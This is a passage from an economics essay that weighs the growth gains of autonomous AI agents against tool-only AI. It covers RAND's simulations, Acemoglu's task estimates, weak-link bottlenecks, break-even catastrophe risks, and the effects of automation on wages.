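Roughly half the simulations should fall below that figure. Even the mean growth rate of 5.8 per cent gives a ratio of only about 2.1. The average of the final ratios is higher because compounding raises the ratio far more in the fastest-growing runs than in the others.

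Suppose nine Agent World economies grow by 4.5 per cent a year and a tenth grows by 18 per cent. Their average growth rate is 5.85 per cent, close to Sytsma's. After 20 years, each of the nine is about 1.6 times as large as Tool World, and the tenth is 18 times as large. The average ratio is 3.3, but none of the ten economies has a ratio close to that.

Sytsma reports that some runs ended with Agent World several orders of magnitude ahead. A single run with a thousandfold lead would add one point to the average of 1,000 runs. The runs that most influence the average are also the least trustworthy, because the model leaves out the shortages of energy, land and materials that an economy that far ahead would run into.

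A lead of 1.65 times would still be worth having. If people shared the gains evenly, a household with £40,000 a year in Tool World would have £66,000 in Agent World. But the lead is far smaller than the headline suggests. Sytsma uses the same simulations to estimate how valuable safety and delay would have to be.

### Tools that never help a worker

Tool World's production function does not include AI, so AI can raise output only by helping researchers make discoveries that increase *A*. If an AI assistant halves the time an accountant needs to finish a set of books, or reduces the time a nurse spends on notes, Tool World's GDP does not rise. This is a strange omission, because most of the AI tools that people now use at work are meant to help in this way.

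If such tools raised Tool World's output by 20 per cent by 2045, which would take only about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year, Agent World's mean lead would fall from 3.55 times to about 3 times (3.55 / 1.2), and its typical lead from 1.65 to about 1.4. These figures assume that only Tool World benefits. People in Agent World could use the same tools, so the true mean lead would be between 3 and 3.55 times, depending on how much of the work there people still did.

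RAND's Tool World is also stricter than many campaigners want. A narrow, controllable machine that sorts parcels or inspects welds could replace workers under Aguirre's rules but not in Tool World. The model's estimate of what a policy like his would cost is therefore probably too high.

Sytsma acknowledges that his simplifications probably favour agents overall. The model has no unemployment, political backlash, rival countries or accidents. Its AI workers start producing as soon as the hardware exists, although Sytsma points out in a later primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), that electricity and the internet took time to affect the economy. Stopping the model in 2045 works against agents, because it leaves out any lead Agent World would build afterwards.

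### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reached one of the lowest well-known forecasts by adding up savings on individual tasks. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the average saving on each. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu estimated that 20 per cent of American work, weighted by pay, is exposed to AI, that firms could profitably use AI for 23 per cent of that work within ten years, and that doing so would cut its cost by 14.4 per cent:

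0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain, would therefore rise by no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade. With extra investment, GDP would rise by about 1 per cent, or at most 1.56 per cent. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks have no clear measure of success, and allowing for them cut his TFP estimate to 0.53 per cent.

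Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because the two estimates count different gains. Acemoglu counts savings on ordinary tasks, which Tool World omits. He leaves out the effect on science that Tool World includes, because large advances seem unlikely to him within ten years. The two gains could largely be added together, so tools would add about 0.3 points a year even on these modest assumptions.

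Estimates of AI's effect on growth depend heavily on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applied a similar formula to newer experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It multiplied a projected productivity gain of 175 per cent on affected tasks by the share of tasks affected (19.9 per cent) and labour's share of costs (57 per cent), giving a total gain of about 20 per cent over ten years.

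That calculation overstates the gain because it treats a rise in productivity as an equal saving in cost. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 64 per cent less time for each task, and no tool can save more than 100 per cent. Correcting this gives a gain of roughly 8 to 12 per cent from the same inputs, depending on how easily the economy can shift towards the cheaper tasks. On those figures, a gain of 20 per cent by 2045 is plausible from tools alone, but only if they keep improving or are used more widely.

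Savings of this kind make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares such a technology to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it but not once everyone had it. The paper's full title also mentions the microscope, which is clearly a tool and has helped scientists make discoveries for centuries. So a tool can have long-lasting effects on growth if it improves research.

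### The same saving, with or without a worker

A more recent model includes a direct comparison between helping workers and replacing them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, extend Acemoglu's approach to 2030. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40 per cent of that work, and it lowers costs there by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 per cent. Labour's share of income starts at 60 per cent, so the approximate gain in TFP is:

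0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

This formula does not depend on whether AI replaces the worker. To a first approximation, a tool that lets a lawyer review a contract for 36 per cent less raises productivity as much as an agent that reviews it alone for the same saving.

GDP does depend on the automated share, because automating a task replaces a worker with capital. The economy then builds more capital, and the worker is free to do something else. The last column below shows the result of setting the automated share to zero in the paper's equations while keeping the other assumptions. It ignores small effects from unemployment and research.

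| Scenario | Share of AI use that replaces workers | GDP gain in 2030 | GDP gain if AI only assisted workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Substantial | 75% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 90% | 32.4% | About 21% |

More than half the gain remains in every scenario. The loss to consumers is also smaller than the loss of GDP, because people have to save to pay for the extra capital. Acemoglu similarly says of his own figures that investment beyond the normal response raises GDP but doesn't add to welfare, since it comes out of consumption. Who would receive the gains depends on what happens to wages.

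The comparison assumes that tools would spread as widely as agents and save as much on each task, which Gwern's argument about delay gives reason to doubt. At a saving of 36 per cent, having the lawyer check the AI's work might add little to the cost, but if AI could do the rest almost for free, checking would become the main expense. Tools would therefore fall further behind agents as AI improves.

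### Weak links

Agents could also raise growth less than expected if there are still tasks they can't do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this bottleneck argument in 2019. Rapid progress on most tasks may not speed up the whole economy for long, because output comes to depend on the tasks that improve most slowly. The three economists also found that growth could explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas.

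The argument rests on how easily one task can make up for another, which economists measure with an *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Below 1, tasks are complements, and the economy needs some of each. Jones and Tonetti combine the amounts done of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, with a formula that becomes very simple when σ is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use:

1 / *Y* = 1 / *Y*₁ + 1 / *Y*₂ + …

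Suppose an economy has two tasks, designing solar panels and installing them, and completes ten units of each. Output is 5. If AI increases design tenfold, output rises to about 9.1. If AI makes design unlimited, output rises to 10 at most. Designers can raise output further by retraining as installers, but once they have, only more or better installers can increase it. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit on how much a computer program can be sped up.

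Automating the last few human tasks matters most. If machines did 90 per cent of tasks almost for free and people did the rest, automating half of the remaining tasks would let the same people spend twice as much time on each task they still had. Going from no automation to 50 per cent would also double the time per task, but it would require automating ten times as many tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects growth to speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

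Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which means that the model breaks down. Even this extreme case takes more than 30 years, because growth cannot explode until the last weak links are automated.

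Critics think these growth projections are too low. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could take on new kinds of work as readily as a general AI system can.

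Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that, even with unlimited computing, people would keep working if machines could not do some essential physical task at any cost. If computing is limited, people would keep working even if automating the task were possible but very expensive. In RAND's model, an AI worker that fits a boiler uses the same amount of hardware as one that answers emails, so physical work is not an obstacle.

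If many tasks will need people anyway, those bottlenecks limit how much more growth agents can produce than tools, so giving up agents sacrifices less. But if AI could do almost everything, requiring a person in each task would preserve the bottlenecks that hold growth back. The restriction would then reduce growth most when AI was most capable, which is also when campaigners most want it.

Jones and Tonetti offer probably the best historical evidence that limiting automation could be expensive. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks firms had automated each year. Few people would ban that sort of automation,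 though. A combine harvester, for example, replaced dozens of farm workers without choosing its own means to an open-ended goal.

### Whether research could take off

The most dramatic forecasts depend on AI doing research, including research on AI. AI researchers would find ways to run more AI researchers, which would speed up growth further. RAND's fastest runs partly work this way, and they are sensitive to φ. Sytsma allows AI researchers to raise or lower φ by up to 0.03. He finds that a change of 0.01 in that effect can move the growth gap between the worlds by almost a percentage point, and by up to three points at the extremes.

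Yet economists disagree about φ by much more than that. Korinek and colleagues take a value of 3.1 from the same research by Bloom and others that Sytsma cites for 0.45. Their measure of knowledge differs from RAND's, and in the units of RAND's equation their figure is about 2. With φ at 0.45, a lasting tenfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology about 170 times more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but only about three times with φ at 2. With the higher value, agents in RAND's model could still multiply the workforce, but the research boom would be far weaker.

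In Korinek and colleagues' model, research adds little to growth by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15.4 per cent a year in the extreme scenario, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Nearly all the growth comes from cheaper cognitive work and the capital that replaces workers. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound on the effect of research, because their model leaves out most of the ways discoveries could improve AI.

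Two other papers look at that feedback more closely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could hold it back, including human labour, computing for experiments and data. If each is hard to replace, adding more of the others achieves less and less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets a given stock of chips run more AI researchers from progress that makes each researcher more capable. Neither is enough alone in this model. Growth can't stay exponential with a fixed number of automated researchers, even if they become more capable, and with efficiency gains alone it slows once the remaining human tasks become the limit.

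A rule that required a person to approve every step of AI research would deliberately impose that human limit and prevent the fastest growth in these models, if such growth is possible. But if the rule covered only AI laboratories, other firms could still use agents for accounting or customer service, and such work produces almost all of the gain by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

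## How much safety would have to be worth

Because RAND's model doesn't include accidents, Sytsma asks how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. Other economists include the danger in their models and ask how much of it people should accept in return for faster growth.

### A guaranteed amount in place of a gamble

Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone earns £20,000 or £80,000 next year. The average is £50,000, but most people would accept a smaller guaranteed sum instead. The guaranteed sum that a person would like exactly as much as the gamble is its *certainty equivalent*. The further it falls below the average, the more *risk averse* the person is.

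Sytsma uses a standard formula for how much a planner values an amount of output, *c*:

utility = *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma) is risk aversion, and when it equals 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of *c*. Sytsma adds up each economy's output through 2045, discounting it by 8 per cent a year, and finds the certainty equivalent across the 1,000 simulations. The required boost is the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise to match Agent World. (Sytsma's report prints this ratio upside down, but the results fit the version given here.)

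| Risk aversion (γ) | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss | Boost Tool World needs | Boost as a multiple of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £45,000 | 23% | 2.8 |
| 1 | £40,000 | 21% | 2.5 |
| 2 | £32,000 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 5 | £23,800 | 14% | 1.7 |
| 10 | £21,600 | 10% | 1.2 |

So Tool World needs benefits worth a total of 1.2 to 2.8 years of 2025 output. A more cautious planner asks for less because the only risk in these simulations is that agents add little to growth, and such a planner gives less weight to the runs in which they add a lot.

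The sums are small for an economy that ends up 3.55 times as large on average, mostly because the gains come late. Agent World usually takes 10 to 15 years to pull ahead, and at a discount rate of 8 per cent, a pound of output in 2045 counts as only 21p. The sums also leave out any output after 2045.

In a footnote, Sytsma assumes that the difference in growth lasts for ever, which raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output. The calculation divides a year's output by the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, an economy that always grows by 2 per cent is worth about 17 years of output, and one that always grows by 4.6 per cent is worth about 29. The formula doesn't work when growth is 8 per cent or more, so it can't value the fastest runs.

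### The chance of losing everything

The same figures can be turned into a break-even risk. Suppose agents bring a probability *p* of a catastrophe that wipes out all output through 2045. At a risk aversion of 0.5, utility depends on the square root of output, so the planner is indifferent between the two worlds when:

(1 − *p*) × √1.23 = 1

This gives *p* = 1 − 1.23^(−0.5), or about 0.098, so a roughly 10 per cent chance of losing everything cancels Agent World's whole advantage.

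At a risk aversion of 1 or more, the break-even risk is zero, because the formula makes zero output infinitely bad. A planner who followed it would refuse agents over a one-in-a-trillion chance of zero output. The next table applies the same method to catastrophes that leave some output.

| Output left after the catastrophe, relative to Tool World | Break-even chance, γ = 0.5 | Break-even chance, γ = 2 |
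|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.15% |
| Nothing | 9.8% | 0% |

The two planners disagree by a factor of about two over a disaster that halves output, and by a factor of about 70 over one that leaves 1% of it. Studying how people treat ordinary gambles with money can't settle the disagreement, because those gambles never involve losing almost everything. The formula also counts only output, with no separate value for being alive. At a risk aversion of 0.5, it implies that a year of life is worth just two years of consumption.

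### Putting a value on being alive

Charles Jones includes such a value in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He adds a constant to the utility formula so that life is better than death even at a modest income. He sets the constant so that a year of an average American's life is worth $250,000, about six times that person's annual consumption.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. At first the gamble is worth taking. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1 per cent risk of death is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and survival matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

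How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should never start. Jones describes the two annual risks as "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

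A second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. This table gives the highest risk worth taking, compared with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year:

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because money can improve a life only up to a limit.

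Jones later asked how much people should pay for safety if AI goes ahead anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than America's annual GDP per head of about $85,000. In his baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. When he varies the assumptions in simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third of them, where the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

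At Jones's value of a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of output, so benefits of 1.2 to 2.8 years of output are worth as much as avoiding a risk of about 1 to 2.4 per cent. Counting growth after 2045 raises the range to about 2 to 6.5 per cent. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks agents increase the risk of extinction by more than that, compared with tools, should prefer Tool World. This threshold is much lower than the 10 per cent from RAND's own formula. The calculation applies an American value of life to everyone and counts only people alive now.

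### Longer lives and cured diseases

The best reply to this caution is that AI might also lengthen lives, a possibility covered in the last column of Jones's table. Extra money is worth less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life keep their value, and a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of extinction. If AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk of extinction at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

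*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

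That threshold comes from a deliberately simple model that counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the threshold is about 44 per cent. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research continues. The best delay is usually short when the initial risk is low and several years when it is higher, and discounting tends to lengthen it.

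Jones and Bostrom both compare advanced AI with doing without it, but the alternative here is Tool AI, which could also cure diseases. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, if tools achieved half of the fall in death rates that agents would, the acceptable extra risk from agents would drop from 29 to about 18 per cent. If tools achieved all of it, and agents added only faster growth, the acceptable risk would be about 4 per cent. Bostrom's threshold changes less. If tools doubled people's remaining years to 80, it would still be 94 per cent before discounting. His case therefore depends on whether tools could also cure ageing soon enough for people alive today.

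### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, but discounting makes those lives count for very little. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives the example of Christopher Columbus. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, his life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. At RAND's 8 per cent, one person today would outweigh 8 billion people living 300 years from now. Leigh accepts such rates for comparing incomes but thinks few people would accept them for comparing lives.

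Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born, so only people who already exist should count. Bostrom adopts that view for his paper and leaves the alternative for later work. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raises Jones's baseline spending on safety from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

But caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution, because a lower discount rate also gives more weight to Agent World's late gains. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations live longer too. That result assumes people must take the risk now or never. If a later, safer system could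 extend lives by as much, someone who cared equally about every generation would have a strong reason to wait.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments shouldn't base their policy on concern for future generations, because that concern would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

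### What a delay costs

Governments could also allow agents but delay their introduction. Sytsma estimates the value of reaching takeoff a year earlier, where takeoff is the date from which each unit of hardware can support a growing number of AI workers. His median estimate is about 60 per cent of 2025 output, or 5 per cent a month. He then divides the lowest threshold, 1.2 years of output, by 5 per cent and infers that safety measures that delay takeoff by roughly 24 months or more would cost more than the benefits that could justify Tool World.

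This inference is weak. The 1.2 comes from a planner with a risk aversion of 10, who largely ignores the fast-growing runs, while the 5 per cent comes from the median run. With the threshold for a risk aversion of 0.5, the limit would be 56 months. The value of a year also varies from 20 per cent of output at the 5th percentile to 380 per cent at the 95th, so even the 1.2 threshold gives limits from four months to six years.

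The 60 per cent figure also has a problem, because Sytsma gets it by moving the whole path of output forward by a year, which counts growth that would have happened anyway. The same calculation gives about 20 per cent for Tool World, which has no takeoff. And if the inference were right, delaying takeoff from 2028 to 2030 would be as large a loss as giving up agents until 2045, even though the economy would still have 15 years of growth after a 2030 takeoff.

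It makes more sense to compare the cost of a delay with the safety it adds. Using Jones's value of a life, even a year's delay that costs 60 per cent of annual output is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point.

Whether it would do so depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that, at full speed, would build AI better than top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company instead devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year, then develops its models on the original schedule. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, development needs only an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the company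 can use the rest for safety research.

The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two. But the company can keep the danger below Gan's monthly limit without a longer delay only if safety research is at least about 70 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate.

### Adopting agents gradually

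*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a risky technology, sector by sector. In its example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being seriously harmful. If it is harmful, people find out after 20 years on average, and by then half the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent after 20 years.

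The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a failure would do the least damage, and speed up later. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, rising to almost 60 if the new one grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it fails, and because a short wait gives up little compared with a very prosperous future. This applies only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits; if the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

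Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. That seems doubtful for AI agents, since companies discovered many of the agents' faults by using them. If people learn through use, it makes sense to try agents early in a few sectors where mistakes are reversible. Delay also carries risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that some dangerous technologies already exist, and that growth can pay for protection against them. They find that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero. This is an argument against stagnation, but the economy in Tool World still grows.

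Without intervention, firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms compete to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it from the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record. Under such a ban, AI agents might be allowed to issue refunds years before they were allowed to run a power grid.

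Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This approach suits the refunds better than the power grid, where the damage could exceed what the firm could pay. If the harm were human extinction, no one would be alive to bring a claim.

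## Theories of work and wages when AI assists or replaces

The costs and benefits above are mostly totals and averages, and an average can rise while most workers' pay falls. Economists who study technology and pay usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An electrician, for example, reads plans, runs cable, traces faults, fills in safety certificates and talks to customers. A new technology can take over some of those tasks, make the electrician better at them, or create tasks that nobody did before.

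Pay depends a good deal on which tasks the technology affects. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that expertise earns a high wage only if it is both useful and scarce. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but American guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn a guard's job within three days. If software fills in an electrician's certificates, the electrician has more time for skilled work, but if it traces faults, an employer can send a lower-paid worker instead.

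Something like this probably happened to taxi drivers. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know the streets, and American taxi drivers and chauffeurs went from earning 67 per cent of the average income in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018. The number of drivers rose by around 60 per cent according to the paper, though its headcounts of 289,000 and 780,000 imply a rise of 170 per cent. The route planner that replaced the drivers' knowledge is the kind of software Karnofsky offered as the model of a safe tool.

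### One tool, two outcomes

Even a tool that leaves a worker's expertise unchanged can raise or lower pay, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose 100 electricians each install ten cables a week at £100 a cable. Ignoring other costs, each earns £1,000 a week. An electric cable stripper then lets each of them install 12.5 a week.

| If the price falls by 1%, customers buy | Weekly pay if all 100 stay | Jobs if pay stays at £1,000 |
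|---|---|---|
| 2% more | £1,118 | 125 |
| 0.5% more | £800 | 89 |

If all 100 stay, they install 1,250 cables a week, and the price has to fall until customers want that many. If customers are eager, it falls to about £89 and each worker's 12.5 cables bring in £1,118. If they are reluctant, it falls to £64 and each worker brings in £800. If employers keep pay at £1,000 instead, the price falls to £80 and the number of jobs adjusts. The dividing line between eager and reluctant customers is where a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 1 per cent, so total spending on cable doesn't change.

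A company needs one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes, but it might commission far more software if software cost half as much. An AI assistant that saved accountants and programmers the same amount of time could therefore cut jobs in accounting and add them in programming.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, all of which normally raise productivity:

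| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on monitor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, often down for the existing experts | Up or down |
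| New task-creating | Fibre optics and heating that senses who is in the room | Up | Up |

They call only the last category "unambiguously pro-worker", because it creates demand for skills that nobody had before and so doesn't put newcomers in competition with existing experts. They think it largely explains why two centuries of automation haven't driven labour's share of income towards zero. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

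"Unambiguously" is too strong for most actual technologies because they combine several categories. The new jobs may also go to people other than those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation removed many production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. The claim is also partly true by definition, because the paper treats jobs that need little expertise as closer to "more work" than "new work". These include the more than 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery.

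### Tools that make experts cheap

The paper's best example is three imaginary AI products for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The Automator watches through a hard-hat camera and tells an untrained person which screw to turn. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and completes the paperwork. Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with very few experts.

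The Automator, the Assistant and Liftoff would affect pay very differently. The Automator would make a mechanic's training almost worthless. The Assistant would let mechanics take on harder repairs, but would also let beginners compete with veterans. Liftoff would open up better work without much harm to anyone already doing it.

Yet none of the three touches the aircraft. A person carries out every step and could refuse, so all three would be allowed under a rule that AI may only advise. Keeping AI a tool therefore does not by itself protect jobs or wages. It would prevent the next stage of the Automator, in which a robot turns the screw as well, but the mechanic's skilled job would already have become an unskilled one.

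Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will usually be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a collaborator can make mistakes and still be useful. A stethoscope helps a doctor even though it doesn't always lead to the right diagnosis, while a robotic surgeon has to be nearly flawless. The argument is good for surgery but weaker for work where mistakes do little harm.

### Why firms might automate too much

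Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms might automate too much, even if using AI to help workers is very productive. One involves workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a specialist £60,000, the specialist could earn only £45,000 in another job, and software can do the same work for £55,000. The firm saves £5,000 by automating, but the specialist loses £15,000, so together they are £10,000 worse off. Managers may also automate to weaken a union. American taxes encourage automation too, because they fall much more heavily on hiring people than on buying software.

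Developers have incentives of their own. The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation, start-ups build what those companies might buy, and many computer scientists regard AGI as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much all this distorts investment, and they rely partly on anecdotes. In the abstract of the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

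Two of their nine policies look especially powerful. Governments pay for about 43 per cent of American health care and 92 per cent of school spending, so they could buy AI that helps nurses and teachers do more. They could also tax labour and software equally. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm* reports that OpenAI has proposed something similar, including a tax on automated labour. The paper also recommends stronger antitrust enforcement, a voice for workers in how firms use AI, legal protection for people whose expertise AI learns from, and looser licensing rules, so that a nurse with good software could do some of a doctor's work. None of the nine policies would prevent a firm from running agents without supervision.

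Gans, the Toronto economist, objects that "pro-worker" is badly defined. A pro-worker technology is supposed to both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a technology that gives it to more people makes it less scarce. Education has the same effect. People who could read earned a premium when few others could, and lost it when schools taught everyone, yet people don't generally consider universal schooling bad for workers.

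Gans also thinks it is very hard to predict which category a technology will fall into. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI teaching assistant that they expect to make teachers more valuable, but it might also let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Gans sees no clear connection between the alleged market failures and the policies, which he calls a "laundry list".

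He is right about the definition, which tracks the price of expertise, although workers also gain from cheaper goods and access to better jobs. Looser licensing shows the problem, since it helps nurses but hurts doctors. The charge about market failures is less fair. In the case of the £60,000 specialist, the firm's private gain differs from the gain to everyone, and equal taxes would remove a known bias. Both the specialist example and the tax argument hold without a definition of "pro-worker".

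### A race between automation and capital

These categories apply to one technology at a time. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages in general as machines take over more tasks, up to AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking.

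They use the same elasticity as the weak-link example, 0.5, so their formula for output is fairly simple:

*Y* = *A* / (Φ² / *K* + (1 − Φ)² / *L*)

Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The formula applies while labour is scarce, meaning *K* / *L* is greater than Φ / (1 − Φ). Once labour is no longer scarce, a worker and a unit of capital are worth the same, and the wage falls to *A*. The next table uses their starting values, with output, capital and wages all set to 100 at the beginning.

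| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 |
| 80% | 175 | 196 | 100 |
| 80% | 300 | 271 | 191 |
| 100% | 100 | 131 | 36 |
| 100% | 300 | 346 | 36 |

If the share of tasks that are automated rises to 80 per cent and nobody builds more machines, workers crowd into the remaining fifth of tasks and their wage falls by more than half. Additional capital reverses this, because machines then do so much of the automated work that the human tasks become the bottleneck. With three times the capital, wages nearly double. But once machines can do every task, human work is no longer a bottleneck, and more capital does not raise wages.

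Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, rapid automation gives way to slow progress on a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse at first and start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up with automation.

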